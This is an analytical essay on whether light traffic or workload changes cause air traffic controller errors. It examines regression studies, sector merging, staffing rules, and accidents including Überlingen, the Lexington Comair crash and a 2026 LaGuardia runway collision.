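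A model using only a few features classified about 80 per cent of the samples correctly, compared with about half for guessing. In high-altitude sectors, the useful features were the number of turns, the number of climbing or descending aircraft and the time aircraft spent in the sector. In low-altitude sectors, they were turns, hand-offs between sectors and "point outs", in which a controller arranges for an aircraft to pass through a neighbour's airspace without handing it over.

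Pfleiderer and Manning had left the plain aircraft count off their list because earlier studies had found it a poor predictor for individual sectors. When they tried adding it for the low-altitude sectors, it contributed nothing. But hand-offs, which were already in the model, had a correlation of .72 with the count, so the model already partly accounted for traffic volume. The result therefore shows only that the count added no information once the activity in a low-altitude sector was known, not that the number of aircraft is irrelevant.

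Two years later the same researchers called the study flawed in *Logistic Regression Analysis of Operational Errors and Routine Operations Using Sector Characteristics* (Pfleiderer, Scroggins and Manning, 2009). The routine samples came from 2005, so any change in the airspace since 2003 could have looked like a cause of errors, and some of the turns in the error samples were last-minute attempts to avoid the error. For the new study, they chose routine samples at random from May 2003, ended the error samples when separation was lost, and left out the evasive turns and climbs.

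The new models were about as accurate, at 75 per cent for low-altitude sectors and 79 per cent for high-altitude ones. The strongest predictor, which the first study had lacked, was the number of flight paths that software projected would cross within ten minutes, ignoring altitude. Each additional crossing doubled the odds that a high-altitude sample was an error and nearly tripled the odds for a low-altitude one.

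Errors therefore tended to happen when more was going on than usual. In a set of 96 samples, half of them errors, sectors averaged 4.5 hand-offs, 2.2 turns and 0.56 crossing paths in five minutes. In a much larger set that was almost entirely routine, the averages were about 3.8, 1.5 and 0.26. If boredom were the main cause of errors, the averages should be lower in the set with more errors.

This design also misses some quiet periods. The routine samples came from five blocks of time over three days, none of them between about 8 p.m. and 6 a.m. in Indianapolis. Including night traffic would probably have made the routine samples look even quieter and widened the gap, so the omission doesn't explain the result. But these data can't be used to estimate how risky the night hours were. In the earlier study, nine errors had no matching routine sample because the sector was closed or combined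 with another at the corresponding time.

The errors that the models missed are more relevant to underload than the ones they caught. In the 2009 study, 31 of the 119 errors happened in traffic that the models classed as routine. In some of those, a controller handling ordinary, undemanding traffic may have overlooked something. Pfleiderer and Manning had already proposed studying such misses, but they listed weather, fixed features of the sector and unmeasured traffic features as explanations, and did not mention low workload.

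A preliminary model misclassified 767 of 2,596 routine samples as errors. Complicated traffic is common, and controllers usually handle it without losing separation.

Pfleiderer and colleagues also noted a puzzle relevant to Murphy's curve. The amount of traffic is the best single predictor of errors nationally, but it predicts them poorly for individual sectors. They suspected that traffic stands out nationally because pooling the data hides differences between kinds of sector. They also criticised two earlier studies, of the Chicago and Atlanta centres, for counting errors per sector, apparently without adjusting for how many hours each sector was open, since a sector that is open longer has more time for errors to occur.

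### What the underload side can reply

Someone who believes in underload can accept all of these numbers and still object to the conclusion.

Murphy and Shapiro fitted a power curve with a positive exponent, which can only rise as traffic grows. It therefore can't show an increase in the error rate at the low end, even if there is one. The close fit doesn't rule out such an increase. At three aircraft, the curve gives 38 errors per million sector-hours. If the true rate were double that, at 76, the difference would barely show on a scale that runs into the thousands, and the fit would still look excellent. Murphy's separate curves for the five centres left out all sector-time with fewer than three aircraft, where the effect of underload ought to be strongest.

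A doubled rate would matter, but how much depends on whether risk is measured per hour or per pair of aircraft. An hour with three aircraft would be about as risky as the curve predicts for an hour with four, and one-ninth as risky as an hour with ten. Per pair of aircraft, though, the rate would be 25 errors per million pair-hours, higher than at any count in the table above. Underload would have to multiply the fitted rate by more than 18 to make an hour with three aircraft as risky as an hour with ten. The existing data are therefore easily compatible with underload affecting how well controllers perform, but hard to reconcile with an effect strong enough to make quiet hours the most dangerous of the day.

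Daily totals have a different weakness. Seelhorst and Hansen's model uses one total for a day with 8,000 flights, though that day includes both a late-afternoon rush and a lull before dawn. If every error on a busy day happened in the lull after the rush, the regression would still attribute the errors to heavy traffic. Seelhorst and Hansen recognised this and suggested that future studies use the conditions in the sector at the time of each error.

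Murphy also concluded that errors increase with workload, but he measured the number of aircraft, which is only a loose guide to workload. If hours at four aircraft include both hard work and near-idleness, their average error rate is a poor measure of the rate during near-idleness alone. Supervisors also tend to combine sectors when traffic thins, so a low count per open sector is not always the quietest condition a controller can face.

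The most important reply is that underload may make quiet hours riskier than they would be if the controller were fully engaged, even if they remain safer than busy hours. Perhaps an alert controller with three aircraft would have 20 errors per million hours and an underloaded one has 38. Both rates are far below the rate at ten aircraft, so a chart of error rates against traffic would still rise between three and ten aircraft in either case. Correcting for exposure therefore can't show whether underload adds errors. Showing that requires comparing engaged and disengaged controllers in the same traffic.

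### What a real rise at the low end would look like

No published study that corrects for exposure appears to have found that the error rate rises as traffic falls to low levels. The rate might still rise at one or two aircraft, but the published analyses were poorly suited to detecting this.

The clearest evidence would be a table of error rates for each exact aircraft count, without a fitted curve, that compares each sector only with itself. A higher rate per hour at two or three aircraft than at five or six would show that light traffic is more dangerous in absolute terms. If the rate were higher in light traffic only when calculated per pair of aircraft or, better, per conflict that the controller had to resolve, it would support the narrower claim that controllers do worse with less to do. Analysts would also need to record whether the sector was combined with another, the time of day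 and how long the controller had been on position. Otherwise they might attribute errors caused by fatigue at four in the morning to light traffic. They would also have to use errors detected by software, not those reported by controllers.

Such errors are so rare that a higher risk is hard to detect in practice. Murphy's curve gives 14 errors per million sector-hours at two aircraft. A centre with 30 sectors open around the clock accumulates about 263,000 sector-hours in a year. Even if a tenth of those had exactly two aircraft, the centre could expect one such error roughly every three years, and a doubling of the risk would take decades to detect. The 119 errors from Indianapolis could not have revealed such a doubling. National data over many years might, because a doubled risk would produce about 28 errors instead of 14 in a million sector-hours at two aircraft.

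Researchers could also count the conflicts that controllers resolve late, with an abrupt turn or climb just before the aircraft get too close. These are more common than losses of separation, and radar data record them at every traffic level. If controllers with two or three aircraft resolved a larger share of their conflicts this way than busier controllers did, that would be evidence of underload that doesn't depend on waiting for errors.

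## Does quiet airspace mean a light load once sectors are combined?

Controllers can be busy even when their centre's traffic is light, because supervisors close positions as traffic falls and give the remaining controllers more airspace. One controller may have as many aircraft at nine in the evening as at five in the afternoon. Some errors in quiet hours may therefore not be caused by too little work.

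### How supervisors merge sectors

Supervisors at American en route centres combine sectors whose traffic is below capacity, mainly to avoid using more teams of controllers than they need (Gupta, 2009). They have few combinations to choose from because controllers qualify on a group of six to eight sectors, known as an area of specialization, and supervisors merge sectors only within that group, according to *Benefits Assessment of Algorithmically Combining Generic High Altitude Airspace Sectors*. Spare capacity doesn't make every combination workable. After researchers and practitioners reviewed the combinations that a computer algorithm had proposed, Gupta concluded that the algorithm might need changes before its choices were acceptable for current operations.

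The numbers in this example are invented. Three neighbouring sectors start the evening with ten aircraft each, and a supervisor later merges them.

| Time | Aircraft in all three sectors | Controllers | Aircraft per controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 p.m. | 30 | 3 | 10 |
| 9 p.m., before merging | 12 | 3 | 4 |
| 9 p.m., after merging | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| 2 a.m. | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Traffic falls by 60 per cent between 5 p.m. and 9 p.m., but the controller who takes over all three sectors has twelve aircraft, two more than anyone had in the rush hour. A chart of traffic by time of day would place an error at 9 p.m. in a quiet period. Twelve is an extreme case, since sectors in Murphy and Shapiro's data rarely held more than ten aircraft. Merging only two of the sectors would give the controller eight, which is within the range where they found the most errors. By 2 a.m. all the sectors are already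 merged and the controller has three aircraft, so merging delays a very light load but doesn't prevent it.

Murphy and Shapiro's curve gives about 229 errors per million hours for three separate sectors with four aircraft each, and about 1,100 for one sector with twelve. If the curve applied directly to a merger, combining the sectors would make errors in that airspace almost five times as likely. This is probably too high, because merging sectors doesn't put more aircraft on conflicting paths. The curve doesn't show whether errors rise because sectors with more aircraft have more conflicts or because busier controllers miss more of them. In the first case, merging should add few errors. In the second, it could add many, because one person has to find every conflict that three people used to find.

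### What comes with the extra airspace

A merged sector covers a larger area, so the controller usually has to zoom out, and five miles takes up less of the screen. Each original sector also had its own radio frequency. Pilots on different frequencies can't hear each other unless the controller links the channels, so two crews may call at once. There may also be more neighbouring sectors and airports to coordinate with. But aircraft no longer need a hand-off where the old sectors met, and combining the sectors removes the risk of misunderstandings between their controllers.

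Splitting the sector again takes time, because the supervisor has to find a second controller qualified for that airspace and the first controller has to brief them. EUROCONTROL's *Study Report on Selected Safety Issues for Staffing ATC Operations* (2006) advises controllers to hand over during lulls, and warns that a very busy team may be unable to give a briefing at all. The incoming controllers would then have to listen to the radio and follow the traffic until they felt ready to take over. The best time to split a sector is therefore before the traffic builds up, when keeping it merged still looks reasonable, because a later split adds a briefing to the work of a controller who may already be overloaded.

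### Which statistics does merging affect?

Combining sectors matters most when researchers measure traffic across a whole facility, such as its hourly or daily total. The 9 p.m. error in the example would then count as an error in low traffic, even though the controller had twelve aircraft. In the studies from 1965 to 1980, investigators judged for themselves whether traffic was light, and some may have been judging the whole facility's traffic.

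The later FAA reports recorded how many aircraft the individual controller was handling, so they would list this error at twelve aircraft. Combined sectors therefore can't explain why 31 per cent of en route errors in the late 1980s happened with six aircraft or fewer. Some of those cases may still have been harder than the count suggests, since six aircraft spread over three combined sectors can be more work than six in one. The count alone doesn't show which cases these were.

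The daily totals suggest that merging sectors only partly makes up for a fall in traffic. If supervisors always merged sectors so that each controller handled the same number of aircraft, a day with twice the traffic would have twice as many sectors open and, other things being equal, twice as many errors. Seelhorst and Hansen found that twice the traffic went with about four times as many errors at approach facilities and six times as many at en route centres. Their figures mix differences between facilities with differences between days, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that controllers are as busy on quiet days as on busy ones.

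### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a controller in Zurich was handling three aircraft when two of them collided near Überlingen, Germany. Everyone on both aircraft, 71 people in all, died. Zurich controlled that part of German airspace under an agreement between the German and Swiss air navigation services. This account is based on *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's federal air accident investigation agency, with times converted to local time.

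Zurich merged all its airspace into one sector every night. The roster provided two controllers and two assistants, who could support the controllers but weren't qualified to control traffic. The sector had two main jobs. A planner compared each flight's paper strips with the radar picture to find future conflicts, and a radar controller gave instructions to the pilots. Once traffic had fallen, one of the two controllers normally went to rest in a lounge and returned in the early morning. An older roster had provided three controllers, so two could work while one rested. The long breaks continued after the centre cut the shift to two controllers, and managers had knowingly tolerated this for years.

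The supervisor went off duty at about 11 p.m., and the second controller left to rest at about 11:15. The remaining controller was then both planner and radar controller, and had some of the supervisor's and system manager's duties. Technicians were reorganising the centre's upper sectors in its computers. From 11:13 p.m. their work put the radar display into a fallback mode that no longer matched new aircraft with their flight plans automatically. It also switched off the visual conflict alert, which the controller didn't realise. The required horizontal separation rose from 5 to 7 nautical miles. At 11:23 p.m. the technicians disconnected the main telephone lines to neighbouring centres, and the backup system then developed a fault.

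When the two controllers agreed on the break, neither knew that a delayed Airbus A320 would be landing at Friedrichshafen, a small airport that Zurich also served. The approach needed its own frequency and a closer view of the map, so the remaining controller set it up on a second workstation and rolled his chair between the two. Under the centre's manual, guiding an aircraft on approach required a controller's unrestricted attention.

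At 11:29:50 p.m. a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft levelled off at 36,000 feet. Twenty-one seconds later, the crew of a Tupolev 154 called the controller and reported the same height. The aircraft were about 64 nautical miles apart on crossing paths. The controller had more than three and a half minutes to notice the conflict and resolve it with an ordinary descent. Both aircraft were flying direct routes instead of the planned ones, so the flight strips didn't show the conflict, and he could have found it only by comparing the strips with the radar. He was busy with the Airbus and tried seven times to telephone Friedrichshafen about it. Controllers in Karlsruhe, whose conflict alert had gone off, tried to call him eleven times and couldn't get through.

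He told the Tupolev to descend at 11:34:49 p.m., a minute too late to keep the required separation and 43 seconds before the collision. He saw it start down, thought he had solved the problem and turned back to the Airbus, whose crew was calling on the other frequency. Meanwhile, the onboard collision-avoidance systems instructed the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb. The Boeing's crew obeyed, but the Tupolev's crew kept following the controller, so both aircraft descended. BFU lists the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev crew's decision to keep descending as the immediate causes.

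The BFU concluded that one controller could in principle have handled three aircraft safely, but that this controller was in no position to carry out safely all the tasks he had taken on. He was doing the work of several positions on two frequencies, with two maps at different scales and a failed telephone. The investigators recommended at least two controllers for Zurich's en route traffic at all times, and a third whenever the centre handled approaches to Friedrichshafen, unless Zurich's approach unit took these over. That standard would have required three controllers that night, because the centre was handling a Friedrichshafen approach.

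Merging the supervisor's job into the controller's also removed the person who would normally have decided to bring in help. The BFU thought that at least one more controller should have been working, given the degraded radar, the telephone fault and the late arrival. The controller believed he could cope. By the time he understood the trouble with the telephones, it was too late to fetch his colleague, who was out of earshot in the lounge. Two staff members with relevant expertise were in the control room because of the maintenance, but nobody had told the controller their role.

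BFU found that the controller's workload increased gradually and continuously on the night of the collision, so boredom is not a good explanation for this accident. It did judge that on ordinary nights he was more likely to lose track of the traffic because of low workload than high workload, but it offered no measurements to support this. Quiet nights may have contributed by making him less likely to ask for help. The investigators thought he didn't ask because his earlier shifts had gone smoothly and he expected this one to as well.

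An analyst who sorted errors by aircraft count would still put Überlingen at three aircraft, among the lightest loads in the data.

### Do merged sectors have more errors?

One accident can't show how much merging raises the risk, especially as Zurich had worked this way for years. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare errors per hour in merged and separate sectors with the same number of aircraft. Such published comparisons are hard to find, and the other evidence is indirect.

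Some of the evidence also comes from Zurich. In May 2001, the same controller let two aircraft get too close while working a sector alone, and two near misses were reported during the official one-person operations that the centre allowed in the daytime. When Swiss authorities questioned the practice, the centre replied that it was common in other countries. The BFU found that nobody had carried out an objective risk assessment. These incidents involved one controller working where there could have been two, which often happens when sectors are combined but isn't the same thing. They also can't be used to calculate a rate without the number of hours that controllers worked alone.

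Rodgers, Mogford and Mogford (1998) grouped the Atlanta centre's sectors by whether they had no, few or many errors between 1992 and 1995. The sectors with many errors were smaller than the rest, which hints that a large area is not dangerous in itself. But designers tend to draw small sectors where traffic is dense, so the small sectors may have had more errors because they were busier. A merged sector also differs from a permanently large one because it keeps the routes, frequencies and procedures of all its parts.

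Merging sectors also makes them harder to compare. Researchers who drop errors, such as the nine at Indianapolis, because they have no matching routine sample lose some of the evidence they would need to study merging.

### Merging as a remedy for low workload

EUROCONTROL carried out its staffing study after Überlingen and the 2001 runway collision at Milan's Linate airport. Researchers interviewed nine air traffic service providers and used their own experts to fill the gaps, so the findings are professional opinion rather than measurements. They concluded that matching staff to traffic is the greatest difficulty at both extremes of workload. Too much traffic can tire controllers, and long periods with too little can make them less alert until they miss something critical. Overstaffing can also leave them bored and distracted.

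For a quiet night with normal equipment, the study suggests combining positions, along with breaks, naps and other activities. Combining positions is partly a treatment for underload, because it gives the remaining controller more to do. That makes sense if underload is a real danger, but it works only if the extra work keeps the controller watching the traffic. At Überlingen, the extra work instead involved a telephone that didn't connect and a second screen.

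The advice is different for quiet nights with degraded equipment. If the degradation is planned, EUROCONTROL recommends having a supervisor on duty, or at least written procedures to support the controller, and extra staff if needed. It also recommends training controllers to move from two people to one and back. Zurich's maintenance was planned, but the supervisor had gone home and the instructions for the work didn't cover which functions the controllers would lose.

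The study recommends that supervisors keep operational staff to the minimum required and plan shifts to avoid a surplus after a peak, but also that qualified people stay close by in case traffic rises. Reopening a merged sector in time depends on having those people nearby, and minimum staffing makes this harder. EUROCONTROL thought that when one person staffs an entire operations room, as happens in some towers at night, help was unlikely to arrive quickly enough in an emergency.

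## What does the Lexington crash show about one controller working alone at night?

Some American airports also combined jobs at night, so that one controller worked both the tower and the approach radar. A controller was doing both jobs at Blue Grass Airport in Lexington, Kentucky, before dawn on 27 August 2006 when Comair flight 5191, a regional jet, tried to take off from the wrong runway, which was too short. The crash killed 49 of the 50 people on board. Unlike the controller at Überlingen, who had too much to do, the Lexington controller had time to count paper strips while the jet accelerated.

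### Two minutes at the wrong runway

The crew should have used runway 22, which was 7,003 feet long and lit. To reach it they had to cross the end of runway 26, which was 3,500 feet long, had no working lights and was open only in daylight. The jet needed about 3,744 feet to reach the speed at which the pilots could lift its nose, according to the FAA's *Bombardier CL-600-2B19*.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates American aviation accidents, reconstructed the sequence from the flight recorders, the radio transcript and an interview with the controller. The times below come from its *Aviation Investigation Final Report*.

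| Time (a.m.) | Comair 5191 | Controller |
|---|---|---|
| 6:02:01 | Crew reports ready to taxi | Tells the crew to taxi to runway 22 |
| 6:03:38 | Taxiing | An earlier flight, American Eagle 882, takes off from runway 22 |
| 6:04:33 | Stops at the holding line for runway 26 | Attending mostly to radar |
| 6:05:15 | First officer reports ready for take-off | Clears the flight for take-off three seconds later |
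| 6:05:40 | Begins turning onto runway 26 a second later | Hands American Eagle 882 to the Indianapolis centre |
| 6:06:05 | Engines speed up for take-off | Has turned, or is about to turn, to paperwork |
| 6:06:33 | Hits an earth bank beyond the end of the runway | Has not seen the take-off |
| 6:07:17 | | Activates the crash phone |

The jet stood at the wrong holding line for about 50 seconds, and the controller had an unobstructed view of that spot, as the NTSB told the FAA. According to *Air Traffic Control* (Hall, 2007), a presentation by the head of the NTSB's air traffic control group, he scanned runway 22 and checked the radar for traffic before clearing the flight. Runway 22 was empty and no other aircraft was present, so he found nothing wrong, and he could do these checks without ever locating the aircraft he was clearing. Neither he nor the first officer mentioned a runway number.

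After handing over the earlier flight, he turned to a console in the middle of the tower and began counting the paper strips for flights he had handled that night. He heard a sound, looked up and saw a fire. When he raised the alarm, he still described the jet as taking off from runway 22.

Traffic was light. Three airliners left within about five minutes, but Lexington usually handled only about six flights overnight, according to AVweb's *FAA Memo Defies Staffing Ability?*.

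### Two hours of sleep

The controller finished a day shift at 2:30 p.m. the previous afternoon and came back at 11:30 p.m. He told investigators that his only sleep in the 24 hours before the crash was a two-hour nap between the shifts. The nine-hour gap was legal, since federal rules required only eight.

The Lexington controller had slept about as much as other American controllers did before a night shift. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) cites FAA research in which controllers averaged 2.3 hours of sleep before midnight shifts. In an FAA survey, 60 to 80 per cent of controllers said they had caught themselves about to doze off on midnight or early morning shifts. Many worked a weekly rotation of two afternoon shifts, two day shifts and a midnight shift, each starting earlier than the last. The break before the midnight shift fell in the afternoon and evening, when people used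 to sleeping at night sleep badly.

Tiredness and light traffic therefore tend to occur together at night. The NTSB's letter also described four serious runway errors by tired controllers, but two of them happened in the daytime, at Chicago O'Hare and Los Angeles.

### A rule that managers passed on by word of mouth

The FAA had already tried to stop this kind of staffing. On 17 August 2005 a lone controller at Raleigh-Durham, working tower and radar together, cleared an arriving aircraft to descend into the path of one that had just taken off. The FAA's vice president for terminal services was surprised to learn that only one person had been on duty. Later that month he told his three area directors that airports with both functions needed two controllers at night, one for the tower and one for the radar. A manager could move the radar work into the tower, but the radar controller had to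 move there too.

He gave this instruction verbally, and the area directors were to pass it to the managers below them, who would pass it to the managers of individual facilities. The FAA's written order had no specific requirement for midnight staffing, and nobody formally checked whether facilities complied until after the crash, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Review of Staffing at FAA's Combined Radar Approach Control and Tower* (2007).

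The auditors examined 62 facilities similar to Lexington. On the night of the crash, Lexington, Duluth and Fargo each had a single controller. The auditors also sampled 2,100 midnight shifts at 15 facilities over the year before, and found one controller on 234 of them, or 11 per cent. Duluth accounted for 133 of those shifts. Without it the share falls to about 5 per cent, so the average is a poor guide to a typical airport. The auditors estimated the share for all 62 facilities at between 1 and 22 per cent.

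Position logs from several facilities showed that even when two controllers were scheduled, they routinely combined every job and took turns, one working while the other rested. Zurich's controllers had the same arrangement on the night of the Überlingen collision.

The Lexington manager had tried to comply. Nine months before the crash he wrote to his staff that "our staffing rarely allows for a second controller" on the midnight shift, according to Government Executive's *Crash probe raises issue of air traffic controller staffing* (2007). He also tried to pass the overnight radar work to the Indianapolis centre. Insurance Journal (2007) reported that the two facilities agreed to this in early 2006 but never did it, but AVweb reported that the manager's request failed. After the crash Lexington hired four controllers within six months and two more later.

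The FAA's written rule took effect on 17 November 2006. It required managers to keep tower and approach control separate "to the maximum extent possible", but let one person cover both during short breaks between 10:30 p.m. and 6:30 a.m. if traffic was very light. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2007) then checked 45 nights at each of 15 facilities and found at least two controllers on every midnight shift. Exceptions to the limit on combining jobs were trivial, such as a 62-minute stint where the auditors allowed 60. The written rule and some hiring had ended the practice, which the verbal instruction had only reduced.

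### How the board divided responsibility

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the pilots' failure to use the signs, markings and lights that would have shown them where they were, and to check that they were on the right runway. It listed as contributing factors the pilots' chat about unrelated matters while taxiing and the FAA's failure to require a separate clearance for each runway crossing.

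NTSB staff proposed the controller's paperwork as a third contributing factor, but the five-member board narrowly voted to leave it out (AviationPros, *NTSB*). Deborah Hersman, who had led the board's work at the crash site, was one of the two members who voted to include it (Associated Press, 2007).

The board's findings still criticise the controller. He missed the jet's stop at the wrong line because he expected no trouble with its taxi and was paying more attention to his radar duties than to his tower duties. He missed the take-off because he was doing a clerical job that could have waited. The board thought he was most likely tired, but it couldn't determine how far this affected his decision not to watch, partly because he didn't consistently watch take-offs. He might have missed this one even after a full night's sleep.

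The board's staff were more definite than the board about whether staffing contributed to the accident. Bill Bramble, the senior human performance investigator, told the meeting that a second controller would probably not have noticed the error and that staffing the shift with one controller did not contribute. Hersman objected that nobody had enough information to know. In its published finding, which is closer to her position, the board said that having one controller was contrary to FAA guidance but that it could not determine whether this contributed.

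Insurance Journal's *Official Blames Safety Flaws in U.S. Aviation System for Comair Crash* (2007) also describes Hersman's concurring opinion. She agreed that the pilots' failure was the primary cause but listed nine further factors, including a tired controller and a short-staffed tower.

People outside the NTSB who blamed staffing had an interest in doing so. Comair, facing more than 30 lawsuits, argued that the FAA had understaffed the tower and overworked the controller. Claims Journal (2008) reported that Patrick Forrey, president of the controllers' union, said he seriously believed two controllers would have prevented the accident, and that the union petitioned the NTSB about staffing. Their interests don't make them wrong, but neither offered evidence about what a second controller would have been looking at.

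### Would a second controller have seen the jet?

Hall told the board that a second controller would have been downstairs at the radar screen, so no one else would have been watching from the tower. This is a strong argument against the idea that a colleague would have spotted the error, but it depends on how the manager arranged the shift. Under the 2005 guidance, he could have put both controllers upstairs, where the second might have looked out of the window.

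A second controller could also have helped by taking over the radar. The FAA argues that a two-person rule would have given the tower controller more time to watch take-offs. The NTSB found that his attention was on the radar during the 50 seconds when the jet stood at the wrong line. But he wasn't short of time. Hall concluded that no radar task had interfered with his tower duties for the Comair flight, and within about half a minute of the clearance he was free to start counting strips. A controller with no radar duties might have started counting earlier instead of watching the take-off.

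The aircraft was in the wrong place from 6:04:33 until it hit the bank two minutes later. It was accelerating for about the last 28 seconds, and for part of that time a warning would have been too late because the jet could no longer stop. The best chance to catch the error came earlier, when the crew asked for take-off clearance. A controller who looked for the jet before answering could have seen it at the wrong line in time to correct the crew before they moved.

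Two other wrong-runway cases that the FAA describes suggest that a controller who is looking can catch such errors, though not always before someone else does. In Seattle in October 2006, a controller scanning the runways noticed an Alaska Airlines jet rolling on a parallel runway. He let it go because there was no conflicting traffic and stopping it seemed riskier. In Miami in April 2007, before dawn, a United Airlines crew began their take-off on a closed runway. By the time the controller asked them which runway they were on, the first officer was already reacting to a truck flashing its lights.

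A second controller would probably have improved the odds at Lexington a little. A rule that made the lone controller look for the jet might have improved them more, and the NTSB's recommendations tended toward this approach. The board asked the FAA to forbid controllers from clearing an aircraft for take-off until it had crossed every runway on its taxi route. It also wanted controllers to stop doing clerical tasks "such as the traffic count" while aircraft were moving in their area. The FAA began requiring controllers to include the runway number in take-off clearances, and by 2010 it required a specific clearance for each runway crossing.

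### What one accident can support

The auditors' figures are only weak evidence that the lone staffing was more than a coincidence. If about 11 per cent of midnight shifts had one controller and staffing made no difference, a crash on a random midnight shift would have had about a one-in-nine chance of happening with one controller on duty. The evidence is weaker still for Lexington, where the manager rarely had a second controller to schedule. Almost any night-time accident there would have happened with one person on duty, whether or not working alone made it more likely.

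It is just as hard to tell whether underload was to blame. The controller had spare capacity, expected nothing to go wrong and used the time for something else, which looks like complacency. Two crews had just found runway 22 without difficulty on the same taxi route, and wrong-runway take-offs were so rare that he would nearly always have been right to expect none. But he was also tired, and he did not always watch departures, which may have been just as true in busier hours. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know how often controllers watch take-offs at different traffic levels and after different amounts of sleep.

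The Lexington crash did not count as an operational error because the crew made the initial mistake. Error counts therefore mostly leave out cases where a controller failed to notice a pilot's mistake, which is the kind of failure one would expect if quiet traffic makes controllers stop looking.

### Sleeping controllers in 2011

The 2006 rule covered only facilities that handled both tower and approach control. An airport whose approach radar was elsewhere could still leave one person in the tower, as Reagan National Airport in Washington did. Just after midnight on 23 March 2011, the controller on duty there, a supervisor on a fourth consecutive overnight shift, fell asleep. Two airliners landed without tower clearance after their crews talked to the regional radar facility. The transportation secretary, Ray LaHood, ordered a second overnight controller for the airport.

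Three weeks later a medical flight landed at Reno, Nevada, while the lone controller was asleep. The FAA then added a second controller to the midnight shift at 26 airports and one radar facility where controllers had been working alone. It also raised the minimum rest between shifts from eight hours to nine, the same amount the Lexington controller had had. In 2024 the agency announced a ten-hour minimum, with twelve hours before a midnight shift.

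These landings ended safely, but they show the danger of a quiet night more clearly than the Lexington crash does. A busy controller gets a radio call every minute or so, which makes it hard to fall asleep unnoticed. The controller at Reagan National was alone in the tower.

Assigning a second controller doesn't fully solve this problem. In February 2011, two controllers were assigned to a midnight shift at Knoxville, Tennessee, as the two-controller rule required, but one slept for hours while the other covered both the tower and the radar. Knoxville was one of the facilities auditors had visited in 2007 when they found that the rule was working.

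### Two controllers at LaGuardia

More recent accidents have also involved controllers doing combined jobs, though in heavier traffic. On the evening of 29 January 2025, one controller at Reagan National was handling both helicopters and airliners when an army helicopter and a regional jet collided, killing 67 people.

On 22 March 2026, an Air Canada Express jet landing at New York's LaGuardia Airport shortly before midnight hit a fire truck crossing the runway. The captain and first officer died and 39 other people were injured, according to AVweb's *NTSB Prelim*. Two controllers were in the tower, the standard number for that shift. The ground controller, who directs aircraft and vehicles on the taxiways, was also in charge of the tower. That controller was dealing with an aircraft that had abandoned two take-offs and declared an emergency, Good Morning America (2026) reported. The local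 controller, who handles the runways, took over both radio frequencies.

The local controller cleared the jet to land and later cleared the truck to cross in front of it. The truck was cleared 12 seconds before touchdown according to the Associated Press' *Seconds before LaGuardia crash, controller cleared the fire truck to cross*, and 20 seconds before according to PBS. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy warned against blaming distraction and called the tower "a heavy workload environment", according to Michigan Public (2026). She said that two controllers on a midnight shift often do the work of several. The NTSB is examining whether two are enough.

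Funk reported in *2 LaGuardia air traffic controllers left work an hour early* that two other controllers had left the LaGuardia tower about an hour early that night. Had they stayed, one of them could have taken back a frequency. The emergency at LaGuardia was occupying both controllers on duty, whereas a second controller at Lexington would have joined someone who already had time to spare.

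## Do sudden changes in traffic cause errors?

The LaGuardia tower had its usual late-night staff when an emergency suddenly occupied both controllers. Cases like this suggest that the danger may come from the change in workload rather than the light workload itself. A controller who has had little to do may react slowly when traffic builds up. A controller who has just finished a rush may instead relax too early and overlook a conflict among the remaining aircraft, which seems to be what Murphy meant by the "post-peak" hypothesis.

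Both ideas would explain errors at low or moderate traffic levels, but the remedies differ. If rising traffic is the problem, supervisors should open sectors before the rush begins, but if it is the let-down afterwards, they should keep the extra staff on for a while after the rush ends.

### Errors before and after the peak

Lowry and colleagues, in their MITRE study of common beliefs about errors, checked whether errors tend to happen just before traffic peaks. According to Schroeder and colleagues, Lowry's team counted the traffic from 30 minutes before to 30 minutes after each of 52 errors from fiscal year 2002. Traffic had already peaked in 61 per cent of the cases and had yet to peak in 30 per cent. In the rest, the error presumably coincided with the peak.

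This counts against the idea that errors come mainly from rising traffic. It fits better with the idea that controllers relax after a rush, since twice as many errors came after the peak as before it. But Lowry and colleagues didn't count the traffic around moments when nothing went wrong, so their figures don't show how often an ordinary moment falls after a peak.

The percentages correspond to about 32 errors after the peak and 16 before it. How strong this is as evidence that changes in load cause errors depends on how quickly traffic builds and clears. If traffic rises and falls at the same speed, a random moment is as likely to come before the nearest peak as after it, and chance would produce a split at least this uneven only about 3 per cent of the time. If a rush takes 20 minutes to build and 40 minutes to clear, two-thirds of moments come after the peak, so we would expect this split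 even if changes in load had no effect. If rushes build slowly and clear quickly, the evidence is stronger than in the first case.

The error itself may also change the traffic count. A controller who has just lost separation may get help or stop accepting aircraft for a while. Traffic would then fall over the next half hour, and the error would appear to have come after the peak.

The category "after the peak" is also loose. It includes controllers who are still busy because their traffic has only fallen from thirteen aircraft to twelve, as well as those whose traffic has fallen to four. Over the whole day, errors seem to rise and fall with traffic. In 1986 and 1987, errors rose to a peak at about 9 to 10 a.m., levelled off, and reached a somewhat higher peak between 4 and 6 p.m.

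A better test would match each error with routine moments when the same sector held the same number of aircraft, and compare how traffic had changed over the previous half hour. Pfleiderer and colleagues came close to this design when they compared errors with routine traffic at Indianapolis, but each of their samples covered only five minutes.

### The first minutes on position

Controllers face an abrupt change each time they return from a break and take over a working sector. This happens several times a day, because the FAA's contract with the controllers' union normally limits a stint on position to two hours. If sudden changes are dangerous, errors should be especially common just after a controller takes over.

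Raw counts seem to show that errors cluster soon after a controller takes over a position. More than 20 per cent of the errors in 1985 happened in the controller's first 15 minutes on position. Schroeder and colleagues also cite an analysis by Pounds and Ferrante of errors from 1997 to 2000, in which 9 per cent happened within 5 minutes, 18 per cent within 10 and 35 per cent within 20. In response, the FAA repeatedly tried to improve the briefing that the outgoing controller gives.

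Whether 35 per cent is a high share of errors for the first 20 minutes depends on how long controllers stay on position. If every stint lasted an hour, the first 20 minutes would make up 33 per cent of working time, so 35 per cent of errors would be roughly in proportion. If every stint lasted two hours, they would make up only 17 per cent of working time, and their error rate would be nearly three times as high as in the rest of the stint.

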